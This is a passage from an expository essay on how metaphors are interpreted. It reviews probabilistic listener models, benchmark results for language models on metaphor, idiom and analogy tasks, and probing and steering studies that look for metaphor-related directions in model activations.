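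The results depended heavily on the type of metaphor. In half of the metaphors, the meaning was a feature that published norms list for the source, such as elegance for swans in "Dancers are swans". The correlation was 0.80 for these and 0.48 for the other half, where some of the model's answers were far from people's. For example, people took "Philosophers are airplanes" to be about creativity, flight and wisdom, while the model's top answers were size, power and competence.

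### What a list of features leaves out

Better ratings would not fix this mistake, because size and power are sensible features of aeroplanes. The listener has to see that a philosopher's thinking rises above everyday matters as an aeroplane rises above the ground. The model cannot represent such a mapping between two situations, because it describes John, or a philosopher, by a list of separate features. In the midwife metaphor, such a list does not include the correspondence between ideas and babies unless we find the analogy ourselves and add it. The comparison programs of Gentner and Steinhart have an advantage for metaphors like this one.

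Some of the listed features can themselves be metaphors when applied to people. Kao and colleagues' participants listed "cold", "cute" and "funny" for penguins. "Cold" is literal for penguins but usually metaphorical for men, and the model has a single feature for both senses, with one probability for penguins and another for men. If the model predicts that "He is a penguin" makes the man more likely to be cold in the sense of unfriendly, the prediction depends on an older metaphor that the model does not explain. The same is true of "slimy", one of the features of frogs, and of people's interpretation of the philosophers as having "flight".

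The model accounts for only some effects of context. P(g) can focus the interpretation on how Dana treats people, much like Leezenberg's thematic dimension. But in the two conversations about the sun, one after a long winter and the other after a trip to the desert, the speakers had the same goal and conveyed opposite things. To predict both meanings, the model would need a different probability for "harms those exposed to it" in each conversation, and it has no rule for changing that probability.

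### Letting language models supply the numbers

Collecting these probabilities from volunteers is slow, but language models can now estimate them. The best evidence so far comes from research on exaggeration. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) studied remarks such as Bob's claim that his new kettle cost $10,000. The researchers asked three models from 2024 to estimate how likely various prices were for kettles, watches and laptops, and how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive. They then put these estimates into a probabilistic model of the same type.

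The probabilistic model's predictions correlated with human interpretations at more than 0.9. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the language models directly what the speaker meant, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.53, because the models leaned towards the literal price. The comparison somewhat favours the probabilistic model, since two of its settings were fitted to the human data. Today's language models may also do better when asked directly. But the result shows that these models had the background knowledge needed for the interpretation and did not use it when asked directly.

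Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did something similar for irony. Their model of a listener first infers which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using. "The weather is amazing" fits amazing weather if the strategy is literal and terrible weather if it is ironic. On 50 short scenarios, half of them ironic, a small language model gave the correct interpretation an average probability of 0.73. Adding the strategies raised this to as much as 0.85. The back-and-forth reasoning between speaker and listener contributed little. Removing the information about which meanings were likely in each situation lowered the probability to between 0.44 and 0.51.

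They suggest metaphor as a next step, but it is harder than irony. The rule for irony is fairly simple, since it reverses the literal meaning. A rule for metaphor would have to state which meanings "shark" can have when said of a person, which is the role of van Dijk's selection function.

A language model could propose the features as well as their probabilities, which would remove the need for a fixed list, but this would not determine which feature the speaker meant. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) gives the example "The computer is a turtle", which could suggest low speed or a long life. Either would be worth knowing about a computer. Which one the speaker meant depends on P(g), and so on whether the conversation is about performance or about buying second-hand. A language model that estimated P(g) from the conversation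 would be doing much of the interpreting, like the one that labels events for YARN.

Researchers have also used the framework to predict how a language model will answer. *Large Language Models Behave (Almost) as Rational Speech Actors* reports that the framework predicts the metaphor interpretations of GPT2-XL, an early model, quite well. This result concerns only the model's answers and doesn't show how the model reaches them.

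### Probabilities and truth conditions

The probabilistic model starts from literal truth conditions, so it can't replace them. On hearing "John is a shark," the literal listener rules out every possibility in which John is not literally a shark. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes semantics in this framework as one of the first steps in working out a meaning, no longer one of the last.

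The last step produces the listener's degrees of belief, which are not metaphorical truth conditions either. If John turns out to be perfectly gentle, the listener's belief of 52 per cent was still reasonable given the evidence, but the speaker was wrong about John. The equations don't define what makes the speaker wrong.

We can add this by taking the feature the speaker most probably wanted to convey and using it as van Dijk used his wider predicate or Stern his presupposed property. "John is a shark" then has the intension {w : John ∈ scary(w)}. Once the probabilities have selected the feature, the facts about John determine whether the sentence is true. If "scary", "dangerous" and "mean" are about equally probable, the theory must also state whether John needs to have all three, as Kwesi's method would require, or just one, as van Dijk's would allow.

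The combination also helps with longer sentences. The probabilistic model can handle a simple denial on its own. If the speaker's two options are "John is a shark" and "John is not a shark", the second lowers the probability that he is scary from 21 to 14 per cent. But "John is a person" would lower it by the same amount in the earlier example, and that doesn't sound like a comment on his character. The model does worse with "If John is a shark, the other side will settle", because the literal reading is true whenever John is a person, so the literal listener learns almost nothing from it. Genovesi's proposal to apply the inference to "shark" alone avoids this problem, and the probabilities can supply the rule his account lacked for choosing a property.

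## How well do language models interpret metaphors?

Since 2022, researchers have tested language models on thousands of metaphors. Models from 2024 score above 95 per cent on some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), while a model from 2026 gets less than 20 per cent of the items right on another. The benchmarks differ in what a model has to answer, how their makers chose the items and how strict the marking is, so these scores don't show that the older models interpret metaphors better.

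### What a correct answer shows

Most of the questions belong to one of five types.

| Task | Sample item | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is "appealed" a metaphor in "The council appealed by case stated"? | The model classifies the word as the annotators did |
| Paraphrase | "The girl had the flightiness of a sparrow." Was she very fickle or very stable? | It can tell the intended meaning from the opposite one |
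| Inference | "He absorbed the costs for the accident." Does it follow that he paid for them? | It draws one correct conclusion |
| Source and target | A picture and its text present a solar farm as a flowing river. What is described as what? | It finds the two things that the metaphor connects |
| Explanation | A user asks for lewd anime because of a misread metaphor in a folk song. | It can explain what the metaphor means |

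A model can succeed at detecting metaphors and fail at interpreting them, or the reverse. It could recognise "shark" as a metaphor in "My lawyer is a shark" without knowing what the speaker means. It could also infer that the lawyer is merciless without treating the sentence as a metaphor, since "shark" has a familiar second sense.

Detection is the weakest test of interpretation, and its results depend heavily on the definition of metaphor. The sentence about the council comes from the Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH, 2024), and many readers would consider "appealed" an ordinary verb there. In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B (all 2024), and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025) on MUNCH sentences. Llama detected 53 per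 cent of the metaphors, and the others detected between 18 and 35 per cent. Some of these misses may be disagreements with the annotators about what counts as a metaphor.

Ye and colleagues also replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". All seven models then reported more metaphors. GPT-4's rate rose from 35 to 44 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 29 to 46 per cent. The models apparently treat any oddity in a sentence as a sign of metaphor. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences had a suitable replacement, and these may already have been easier.

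*Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) has models annotate full texts rather than single sentences, because many metaphors extend beyond one word and readers need the surrounding text to interpret them.

### The benchmarks of 2022 to 2024

Fig-QA (2022) pairs metaphors that begin the same way but mean opposite things, such as "The girl had the flightiness of a sparrow" and "The girl had the flightiness of a rock". In the original version, the model chooses between two paraphrases. IMPLI (2022) tests inference, using wrong conclusions that are as close as possible to the original wording. For example, "he absorbed the costs for the accident" has the wrong conclusion "he absorbed the sunlight after the accident". For FLUTE (2022), GPT-3 wrote literal sentences that either follow from a metaphor or contradict it, and people corrected them.

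The table compares early scores with those that larger models reached in a 2025 study.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Fig-QA | GPT-3 Ada (2020): 61%; RoBERTa-large (2019), after extra training: 90% | Llama 3.3 70B (2024): 89% |
| IMPLI | RoBERTa-large (2019): 86% | Qwen2.5 72B (2024): 95% |
| FLUTE | T5 (2019), after training on literal inferences: 82% | Qwen2.5 72B (2024): 88% |

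The apparent lack of progress on Fig-QA since RoBERTa is based on a comparison with Llama, which had a different task. RoBERTa chose between two paraphrases, at least one of which had to be wrong, while Llama judged one paraphrase at a time.

The task in MUNCH is to replace a metaphorical word with a literal one, such as "appealed" with "petitioned". Ye and colleagues had their seven models list twenty substitutes for each metaphorical word, once with the sentence and once with the word alone. They gave a score of 1 if the two lists shared any word, and otherwise a lower score based on how similar the closest words were. The averages ranged from 73 to 82 per cent. A model that ignored the sentence would get a high score, but so would one that used it well, because "petitioned" is a sensible substitute for "appealed" with or without the sentence. Two lists of twenty words can also easily share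 a word. Ye and colleagues rightly avoid concluding that the models ignore context.

### Seven models on five datasets

The later scores in the table come from the broadest comparison of these datasets. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) combined 2,188 sentence pairs from Fig-QA, 668 from IMPLI and 248 from FLUTE with 613 from an older inference test, Figurative-NLI, and 598 from their own dataset, Meta4XNLI. Most pairs in the first four datasets were made by replacing a metaphorical expression with a literal one. Meta4XNLI uses sentences from existing inference tests, in which annotators later marked the metaphors. For example, "The Great Depression hit California hard" does not entail "California's economy has always thrived".

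The models were Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B (all 2024), and Gemma 3 4B and 27B (both 2025). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri compared five prompts. Two asked for the answer "entailment" or "other", and two asked for "yes" or "no". One prompt of each type included two solved examples, including that "My heart is broken" does not entail "I am happy". The fifth prompt also told the model that it was an expert linguist and explained the task. They call it a chain-of-thought prompt, which normally means that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. But the prompt limited the answer to "yes" or "no", and the software stopped each reply after five tokens, or pieces of words. The scores therefore measure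 immediate judgements, and a model that reasons first might do better.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected small models' scores. Llama 3 8B scored 39 per cent on IMPLI with the plain yes-or-no question and 83 per cent with the most detailed prompt, although its knowledge of metaphors was the same both times. Any reply that contained neither of the permitted words counted as wrong, which could explain how a model scored below chance. The larger models' scores varied much less. Qwen2.5 72B scored 94.6 per cent on IMPLI with the plain question and 95.0 per cent with the detailed one.

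With the detailed prompt, Qwen2.5 72B averaged 90.7 per cent across the five datasets, Llama 3.3 70B 89.9 per cent and Gemma 3 27B 88.4 per cent. The four smaller models averaged between 80 and 86 per cent. These figures are means of all five scores, because some of the published averages omit a dataset. On another dataset, *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) reports accuracies of about 70 to 86 per cent for open models from 2023 and 2024, which were given four examples first.

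### Does shared wording explain the scores?

In many of these pairs, the two sentences are almost identical. Figurative-NLI pairs "The company released him after many years of service" with "The company fired him after many years of service", which follows from it, and with "The company hired him after many years of service", which doesn't. A model could get both right by knowing that hiring is the opposite of releasing, without understanding the rest of the sentence.

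Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested the influence of wording by having another language model, Command R+ (2024), rewrite every metaphorical sentence literally. If metaphors were the main difficulty, scores should have risen. They measured the difference in wording by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. A low distance means that the sentences share most of their wording. These are the results for Qwen2.5 72B with the detailed prompt:

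| Dataset | Distance, original | Score, original | Distance, rewritten | Score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4% | 24 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0% | 35 | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5% | 37 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2% | 36 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5% | 108 | 88.6% |

Rewriting increased the distance and lowered the score in all five datasets. Across the original versions of the first four datasets, scores also fell as the distance grew. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does, and that any apparent ability to understand metaphors comes from surface features, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge.

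The results support the weaker conclusion that a high score on Figurative-NLI or IMPLI is poor evidence that a model can handle metaphors in ordinary prose, because scores tend to be higher where there is more overlap. But Meta4XNLI has by far the least overlap and the longest sentences, and Qwen2.5 72B did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. The smaller models are another exception. On Fig-QA, all four scored higher when the metaphors were removed, even though overlap fell, so the metaphors themselves do seem to have been the difficulty for them. Gemma 3 4B rose from 71 to 78 per cent and Llama 3 8B from 76 to 82 per cent.

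Some of the lower scores also come from faulty rewriting. In one Meta4XNLI item, the first sentence says that a woman was the muse of the fashion house Chanel for seven years, and the second says that she was Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the first sentence to say that she worked as a model for Chanel. Qwen2.5 72B then answered that the second sentence didn't follow. This is correct, since a fashion model need not be a muse, but it was scored as an error because the answer key hadn't been updated. Other "literal" versions still contained metaphors, such as "Her mind is very sharp" for "Her mind is a steel trap".

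Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found 375 pairs that Qwen2.5 72B got right in the original but wrong after rewriting. They describe the types of error but don't say how many of the 375 belong to each. Without that count, we can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of bad paraphrases.

### Mistakes by the model and mistakes in the test

Ye and colleagues turned Fig-QA into a test with four options per question, and the seven models they tested scored between 46 and 52 per cent. One question used the metaphor "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue". The correct option was that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm. The question should be easy, because the other three options all described the blanket as warm or cosy.

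GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Turbo all scored between 50.8 and 51.7 per cent. Ye and colleagues call this near chance, but guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Such different models are also unlikely to misunderstand nearly the same share of metaphors. A fault shared by many items, or a fault in the marking, seems more likely, but confirming this would require the full set of answers.

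Another example looks like a real misreading. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" is meant as an insult, based on the stereotype that lawyers are dishonourable. One model took it to mean that the monks "had the privilege of legal representation". This reading fits the words "had the honor of", but it treats the lawyer as someone the monks hired. The paired metaphor, "The monks had the honor of a knight", did not cause this problem. A model may need both sentences to recognise the intended pattern, as a human reader might.

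### Getting every part right at once

The benchmarks so far score each ability separately. *M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a joint score. Its 1,000 items, each a picture with a short text, come from advertisements and social media, and 510 contain a metaphor. The model has to decide whether there is a metaphor, name its target and source, and classify the overall attitude as positive, neutral or negative. If there is no metaphor, the correct target and source are both "None". The joint score counts only items with all four answers correct.

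| Model | Metaphor or not | Target | Source | Attitude | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 58.1% | 72.4 | 71.2 | 75.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 63.5% | 67.5 | 66.5 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 52.9% | 72.1 | 71.4 | 75.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 59.3% | 68.7 | 67.0 | 75.7% | 18.4% |

The target and source scores measure how similar the model's wording is to the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so they are not percentages of correct answers. An answer must score at least 75 to count towards the joint score.

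A joint score is bound to be lower than the separate ones. A model that got each of four answers right 75 per cent of the time, independently, would get all four right for only 32 per cent of the items. The comparison is still useful because it shows that high separate scores don't guarantee a high joint score. GPT-4o has the best target score in the table and almost the best source score, but it rarely gets a whole item right. Detection is a major weakness for all four models, given that always answering "metaphor" would be correct for 51 per cent of the items.

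These low scores don't represent the models' performance on ordinary metaphors, because Jiang and colleagues selected hard items. They gave a larger collection to five models, including GPT-5.5, and kept the 1,000 items on which the models disagreed. People found these items hard too. The three human annotators disagreed on 307 of them, and a senior annotator had to decide those.

Jiang and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-4o's errors by cause. In 43 cases the model relied on a slogan or other text and overlooked the picture, and in 21 it failed to interpret the picture. In another 26, it answered at a different level of detail, naming a general theme instead of the objects in the metaphor. For the solar farm that looks like a river, for instance, a model might answer "low-carbon development" and "environmental protection". That answer misses the analogy but may capture the point of the picture,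 so it might deserve partial credit.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from 2025, on 8,989 similar items, which raised its joint score from 10.8 to 37.9 per cent. A better prompt raised GPT-5.5's score only to 23 per cent. On the same 100 errors, training reduced Qwen's mismatches in level of detail from 26 to 6, but its failures to understand the picture only from 21 to 15. So part of what it learned was probably the annotators' preference for concrete objects over themes.

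The models also had to explain which parts of the picture and text supported their decision about the metaphor. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), marked these explanations against references that people had checked. The marks don't count towards the joint score, and an explanation gets zero if the decision was wrong. GPT-5.5 averaged 29.7 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.6. On the items where the decision was right, the averages are about 50 and 82. Sonnet 4.6 was barely better than chance at detecting metaphors in this test, but when it was right, it usually gave good evidence.

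### Idioms and proverbs in Moroccan Darija

Almost all the metaphors discussed so far were in English, the language for which models have the most training text. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco. Their dataset has 423 standalone expressions and 1,801 sentences containing figurative expressions. In Darija, a person who is "cut from a tree" has no family or social ties, and one with "dough in his belly" is hiding something.

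The models translated the Darija into English and, in a separate task, chose between a literal and a figurative translation. For the first task, a language model rated each translation from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the meaning. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three native speakers (0.82). The table shows results for expressions without a surrounding sentence.

| Model | Translation, no examples | Translation, six examples | Choice, no examples | Choice, six examples |
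|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 3.13 | 3.75 | 61% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 2.96 | 3.84 | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 2.67 | 3.39 | 39% | 97% |

Sonnet 4.6 probably learned from the six examples to choose the figurative translation. It can't have learned the meanings of hundreds of Darija expressions from them, and R'baiti and colleagues removed the example expressions from the test. The model must have already learned most of the meanings, or been able to tell which option sounded figurative.

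The results for Opus 4.6 give even stronger reason to doubt this format. With six examples, it produced the best translations of all the models but still scored only 50 per cent when choosing between two options. Several much weaker models also scored almost exactly 50 per cent, the score a model would get by always giving the same letter. A problem with the answer format is a more likely explanation than a failure to understand Darija.

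Models differed in the translation task. When given no examples, the best Arabic-centred model, Atlas-Chat 27B, averaged 2.37 for expressions on their own, and the weakest models were close to 1. Translations improved when the expression appeared in a sentence, and GPT-4.1's average rose from 3.13 to 3.82. This gain may be larger than a natural context would give, because a language model wrote most of the sentences after seeing the intended meaning, and people then checked them. For example, the sentence about the man with dough in his belly goes on to say that his intentions don't seem clear.

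R'baiti and colleagues also examined 100 of GPT-4.1's translations by hand. They labelled 57 as correct, 43 as too literal and seven as having a shifted meaning, and a translation could have more than one label. Some of the literal translations are still easy to understand. In one, GPT-4.1 kept the image of a man trying to cover the sun with a sieve, followed by the remark that everyone knows the truth. An English reader can work out the meaning given in the reference, that the man is trying to hide something obvious, and a human translator might also keep the image. "Life goes around" for "What goes around comes around" is a worse translation, because it loses the idea that people get what they deserve.

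The dataset combines metaphors with idioms and proverbs and gives no separate score for each. Speakers have to learn many of these expressions one at a time, so the results reflect knowledge of Moroccan usage as well as the ability to interpret metaphors. The dataset also has no matching English set, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the language.

R'baiti and colleagues summarise similar findings for other languages. Kabra and colleagues (2023) found that figurative expressions in seven languages often depend on local culture, and that the models of the time interpreted them poorly without examples. In a Persian test from 2026, most of the six models had trouble telling real idioms and proverbs from plausible invented ones. These findings don't show that the newest models have the same trouble.

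### Literary metaphors and human readers

Few studies directly compare models and people on new literary metaphors. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak in which human judges preferred GPT-4's interpretations of such metaphors to those of college students. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so a model had reached these students' level, at least in the judges' view, several generations ago. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 found the best interpretation of each metaphor. Its fluent style may have influenced the judges, and college students are a modest standard for literary interpretation.

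*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) has since set a higher standard, with 236 questions about language and literature. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote both the questions and the ideal answers. Experts then marked the answers of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 received 72 per cent of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 60 per cent. All three models are from 2026, but their developers already have newer ones.

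These scores cover many kinds of question, with no separate score for metaphor. The average for literary analysis was 35 per cent, but this includes small models and two models not trained to follow instructions. The three leading models received full credit for 53 per cent of the skills that the experts assessed on textual and literary questions, compared with 73 per cent on logic questions.

In many of the errors that Foster and colleagues describe, a model gives only one reading of a phrase that has two. In one question, a speaker announces a long backstory and the other person replies "Drop the lore man". The reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and the ideal answer gives both. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) chose one reading and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other. Models that do this could also have trouble with metaphors like "Dana is the sun" if the conversation doesn't make clear whether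 the sun is welcome.

The published discussion includes only one question about a metaphor, the one about the folk song. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B (both 2024) and GPT-OSS 120B (2025) refused to answer and did not discuss the metaphor. Qwen3 235B (2025) declined the request for lewd anime but explained what the metaphor meant. The three refusals don't show whether those models understood the song.

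Models can also make mistakes when they mark other models' answers. In one question, Jane writes down a gardener's phone number and asks Rob, who is wearing a bright shirt, "Where did you get this number?" He answers that he picked it up in a vintage shop. "Number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing, so Rob is pretending that she asked about his shirt. GPT-OSS 120B's answer instead involved an invented vinyl record with a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B (2025) gave this answer full credit even though it had been given the ideal answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it zero.

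## Do language models compute the mappings that the theories describe?

A language model that infers "My lawyer is merciless" from "My lawyer is a shark" may have retrieved the familiar second sense of "shark", or it may have matched sharks with lawyers and prey with opponents, as Steinhart's theory requires. Only the second method would work for a metaphor that nobody has used before.

Researchers can test whether a model computes a mapping or remembers an answer by setting problems where remembering an answer doesn't help. They can also look for the mapping's counterparts inside the network and check whether changing them changes the answer.

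### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The best-known problems of the first kind use strings of letters. Suppose an invented alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" changes to "m q t", what should "q a t" change to? The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the invented alphabet, so the answer is "q a z". A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would answer "q a u".

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, recount the dispute over letter-string analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings in the normal alphabet. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply, while people did about as well as before. Webb and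 colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better on scrambled alphabets when they could run code to count positions, so counting may have been part of the difficulty.

Long and colleagues gave the 2025 version of the test to five newer models. Each model solved 600 problems with neighbouring letters and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
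| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the 2025 study scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version, and four of the five models scored higher. The weaker models failed mainly on particular rules. When they had to fix the one wrong letter in a sequence of letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 per cent right and Kimi-K3 got 48 per cent.

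The 2024 drop was therefore specific to the models of that time. GPT-5.4 scored 99 per cent, which it could not have done by following the order of the ordinary alphabet. All the problems used the same scrambled alphabet, so the result may not hold for others, and models trained after 2025 may have seen similar problems in training.

Solving letter strings is very different from interpreting metaphors. The problem gives the order of the letters and shows the change, so the model doesn't have to decide which relation matters. The model may also work out the answer in writing, one letter at a time. GPT-5.4's accuracy with neighbouring letters fell to 89 per cent at low reasoning effort. These scores show that a model can apply a relation to unfamiliar material, but not that it does so when it reads "My lawyer is a shark".

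### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a layer carries information about metaphor, researchers record its activations for sentences labelled literal or metaphorical, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries the information, but the model may not use it.

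To test whether a model computes these mappings, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one sentence into the processing of another and see whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activations. A direction is a list of numbers, often the average activations for one kind of sentence minus the average for another.

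Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, used steering to test whether two Llama 3.1 models have a general representation of relations such as "opposite of". Their prompts mixed two tasks. For example, one prompt paired "indoor" with its opposite, "outdoor", and "noise" with its French translation, "bruit", then asked about "export". Adding activations taken from prompts about opposites made the models more likely to answer with the opposite. Activations from prompts about opposites written in French also did this, so the representation is not specific to one language.

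Opiełka and colleagues found nothing comparable for "next" and "previous". The activations grouped the problems by format or by the familiar list they used, such as the alphabet or the days of the week. They link this to the trouble these models have with letter strings. The absence matters for the theories of analogy because a mapping can preserve a relation only if the relation is the same on both sides.

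### Relations that a model has but doesn't apply

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied problems like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", which a model should complete with "George Orwell". To avoid counting remembered answers, they discarded an item if the model already produced "George Orwell" after "*1984* is to" alone. They also discarded items if the model failed to identify who wrote the books.

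In three models from 2023 and 2024, the relation "author of" could often be read from the activations when the model answered correctly, and much less often when it failed. Lee and colleagues took analogies that a model got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the errors. For the rest, they copied the activations at the second item, here "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which corrected another 26 to 38 per cent. The second figure is for the combination of layers that worked best, so it may be somewhat high. The result still suggests that models sometimes find the relation but fail to apply it to the new item.

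Lee and colleagues' experiment with stories comes closer to a mapping in Steinhart's sense. Models read a story and had to decide which of two others was analogous to it, when the wrong one shared more nouns with the first story. For each word in the first story, the researchers found the word in each of the other stories with the most similar activations, and counted the pair if the match also held in reverse. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When a model chose correctly, the first story had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story than with the wrong one, but when it chose wrongly, the wrong story had more in most layers.

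Word similarity can't easily explain this, because it would favour the story with the similar nouns. The pairs look like counterparts, but Lee and colleagues showed only that the matches accompanied correct answers. They did not alter the matches to see whether the answers would change.

### A counterpart by addition

The internal evidence closest to the formal definition comes from a small artificial model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, define an analogy as a one-to-one function F between two sets of items such that

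r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y)

for any two different items x and y, where r gives the relation between them. This is a strict version of Steinhart's condition, with nothing left unmatched on either side.

They trained a one-layer network on invented facts about both sets, together with most of the pairs of counterparts, and tested it on pairs they had held back. The network first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later found the missing counterparts. By then the items had moved into similar arrangements in the two sets. The network found a counterpart roughly by adding the same list of numbers, f, to any item:

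F(x) ≈ x + f

The ability did not appear when there were too few different relations to tell the items apart, or when the researchers held back 90 per cent of the pairs. It also declined as they weakened the correspondence between the two sets. Metaphors rarely offer a perfect correspondence, and even Steinhart's midwife analogy has gaps. The researchers also gave the network a special symbol as a cue to look for a counterpart, while a reader of "Juliet is the sun" has only the word "is".

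Minegishi and colleagues then gave Gemma 2, a pretrained language model from 2024, a puzzle with two small sets of made-up items. In the later layers, the model's representations of corresponding items moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable, though the researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) describes a simpler way for properties to transfer in simplified models. Training a model on properties that two things share gives them similar activations, and what the model learns about one then transfers to the other. Such a model could transfer a property from sharks to lawyers without matching any relations, so successful transfer alone isn't evidence for structure mapping. This process is closer to the similarity in Hintikka and Sandu's meaning lines than to analogy.

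### A direction for metaphor

*The Geometry of Metaphor* (October 2026) applies probing and steering to metaphors themselves. The study used three sets of very simple sentences and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, which ranged from about 7 to 72 billion parameters. The first set had 130 noun metaphors, such as "The bear is a whale", rewritten from Fig-QA. The second contrasted literal and metaphorical uses of adjectives, as in "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". The third was much larger and covered adjectives from eight domains, including temperature, taste and depth. The models had to label sentences as literal or metaphoric, judge paraphrases, or explain what an adjective meant.

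Patching showed that the activations at the full stop after the sentence strongly influenced the label. At that position, a straight boundary could more or less separate literal from metaphorical sentences. The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 8B along the difference between the two groups' average activations. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete shift from one label to the other), the effect for adjectives was 0.23 one way and 0.47 the other. A direction learned from the noun metaphors worked at least as well on the adjectives, at 0.23 and 0.67. The direction learned by a probe, a standard classifier trained on the same activations, had almost no effect (about 0.05 or less), which shows why a probe alone is weak evidence.

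The researchers also searched for a small set of directions along which replacing the activations would flip the label. Directions found using all eight domains together flipped the label for 64 to 84 per cent of test sentences, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did better in every domain than directions found for that domain alone. Because the general search had more training data, the researchers repeated it on Gemma 2 9B with fewer examples. The general directions were then clearly better in five domains, about equal in one, and worse for light and temperature. If the researchers cut the data to 255 examples per domain, as the description suggests, the general search still used more examples in total. It also used examples from every domain, so the comparison doesn't test whether the directions work on an unfamiliar kind of metaphor.

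Models could simply be preparing the word "metaphoric" at the full stop, since the prompt asks for a label. The explanation task suggests that they do more than this. Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy", said of a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery" without steering and as "extremely cold and unfriendly" with it. Steering by the difference in averages turned 26 to 52 per cent of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but only 3 to 28 per cent of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. These results needed five times the normal strength, and at normal strength almost nothing changed. Another language model judged the explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 79 per cent of the model's judgements.

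### A signal or a mapping?

In the pavement example, the researchers pushed the model towards metaphor in general, not towards unfriendliness, so the model must have got "unfriendly" from what it had learned about the word "icy". In van Dijk's notation, the direction corresponds to the asterisk, which marks a predicate as metaphorical, and not to the selection function, which supplies "unfriendly". The direction could also be compared to Stern's operator Mthat, which is the same for every metaphor and leaves the properties to the context.

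The direction's success across domains is further evidence that it doesn't specify a mapping. A mapping from temperature to feelings differs from a mapping from depth to ideas, so a direction that works for both can't specify either. The paraphrase task doesn't provide a mapping, because its direction separates apt paraphrases from inapt ones without identifying what in one domain corresponds to what in the other.

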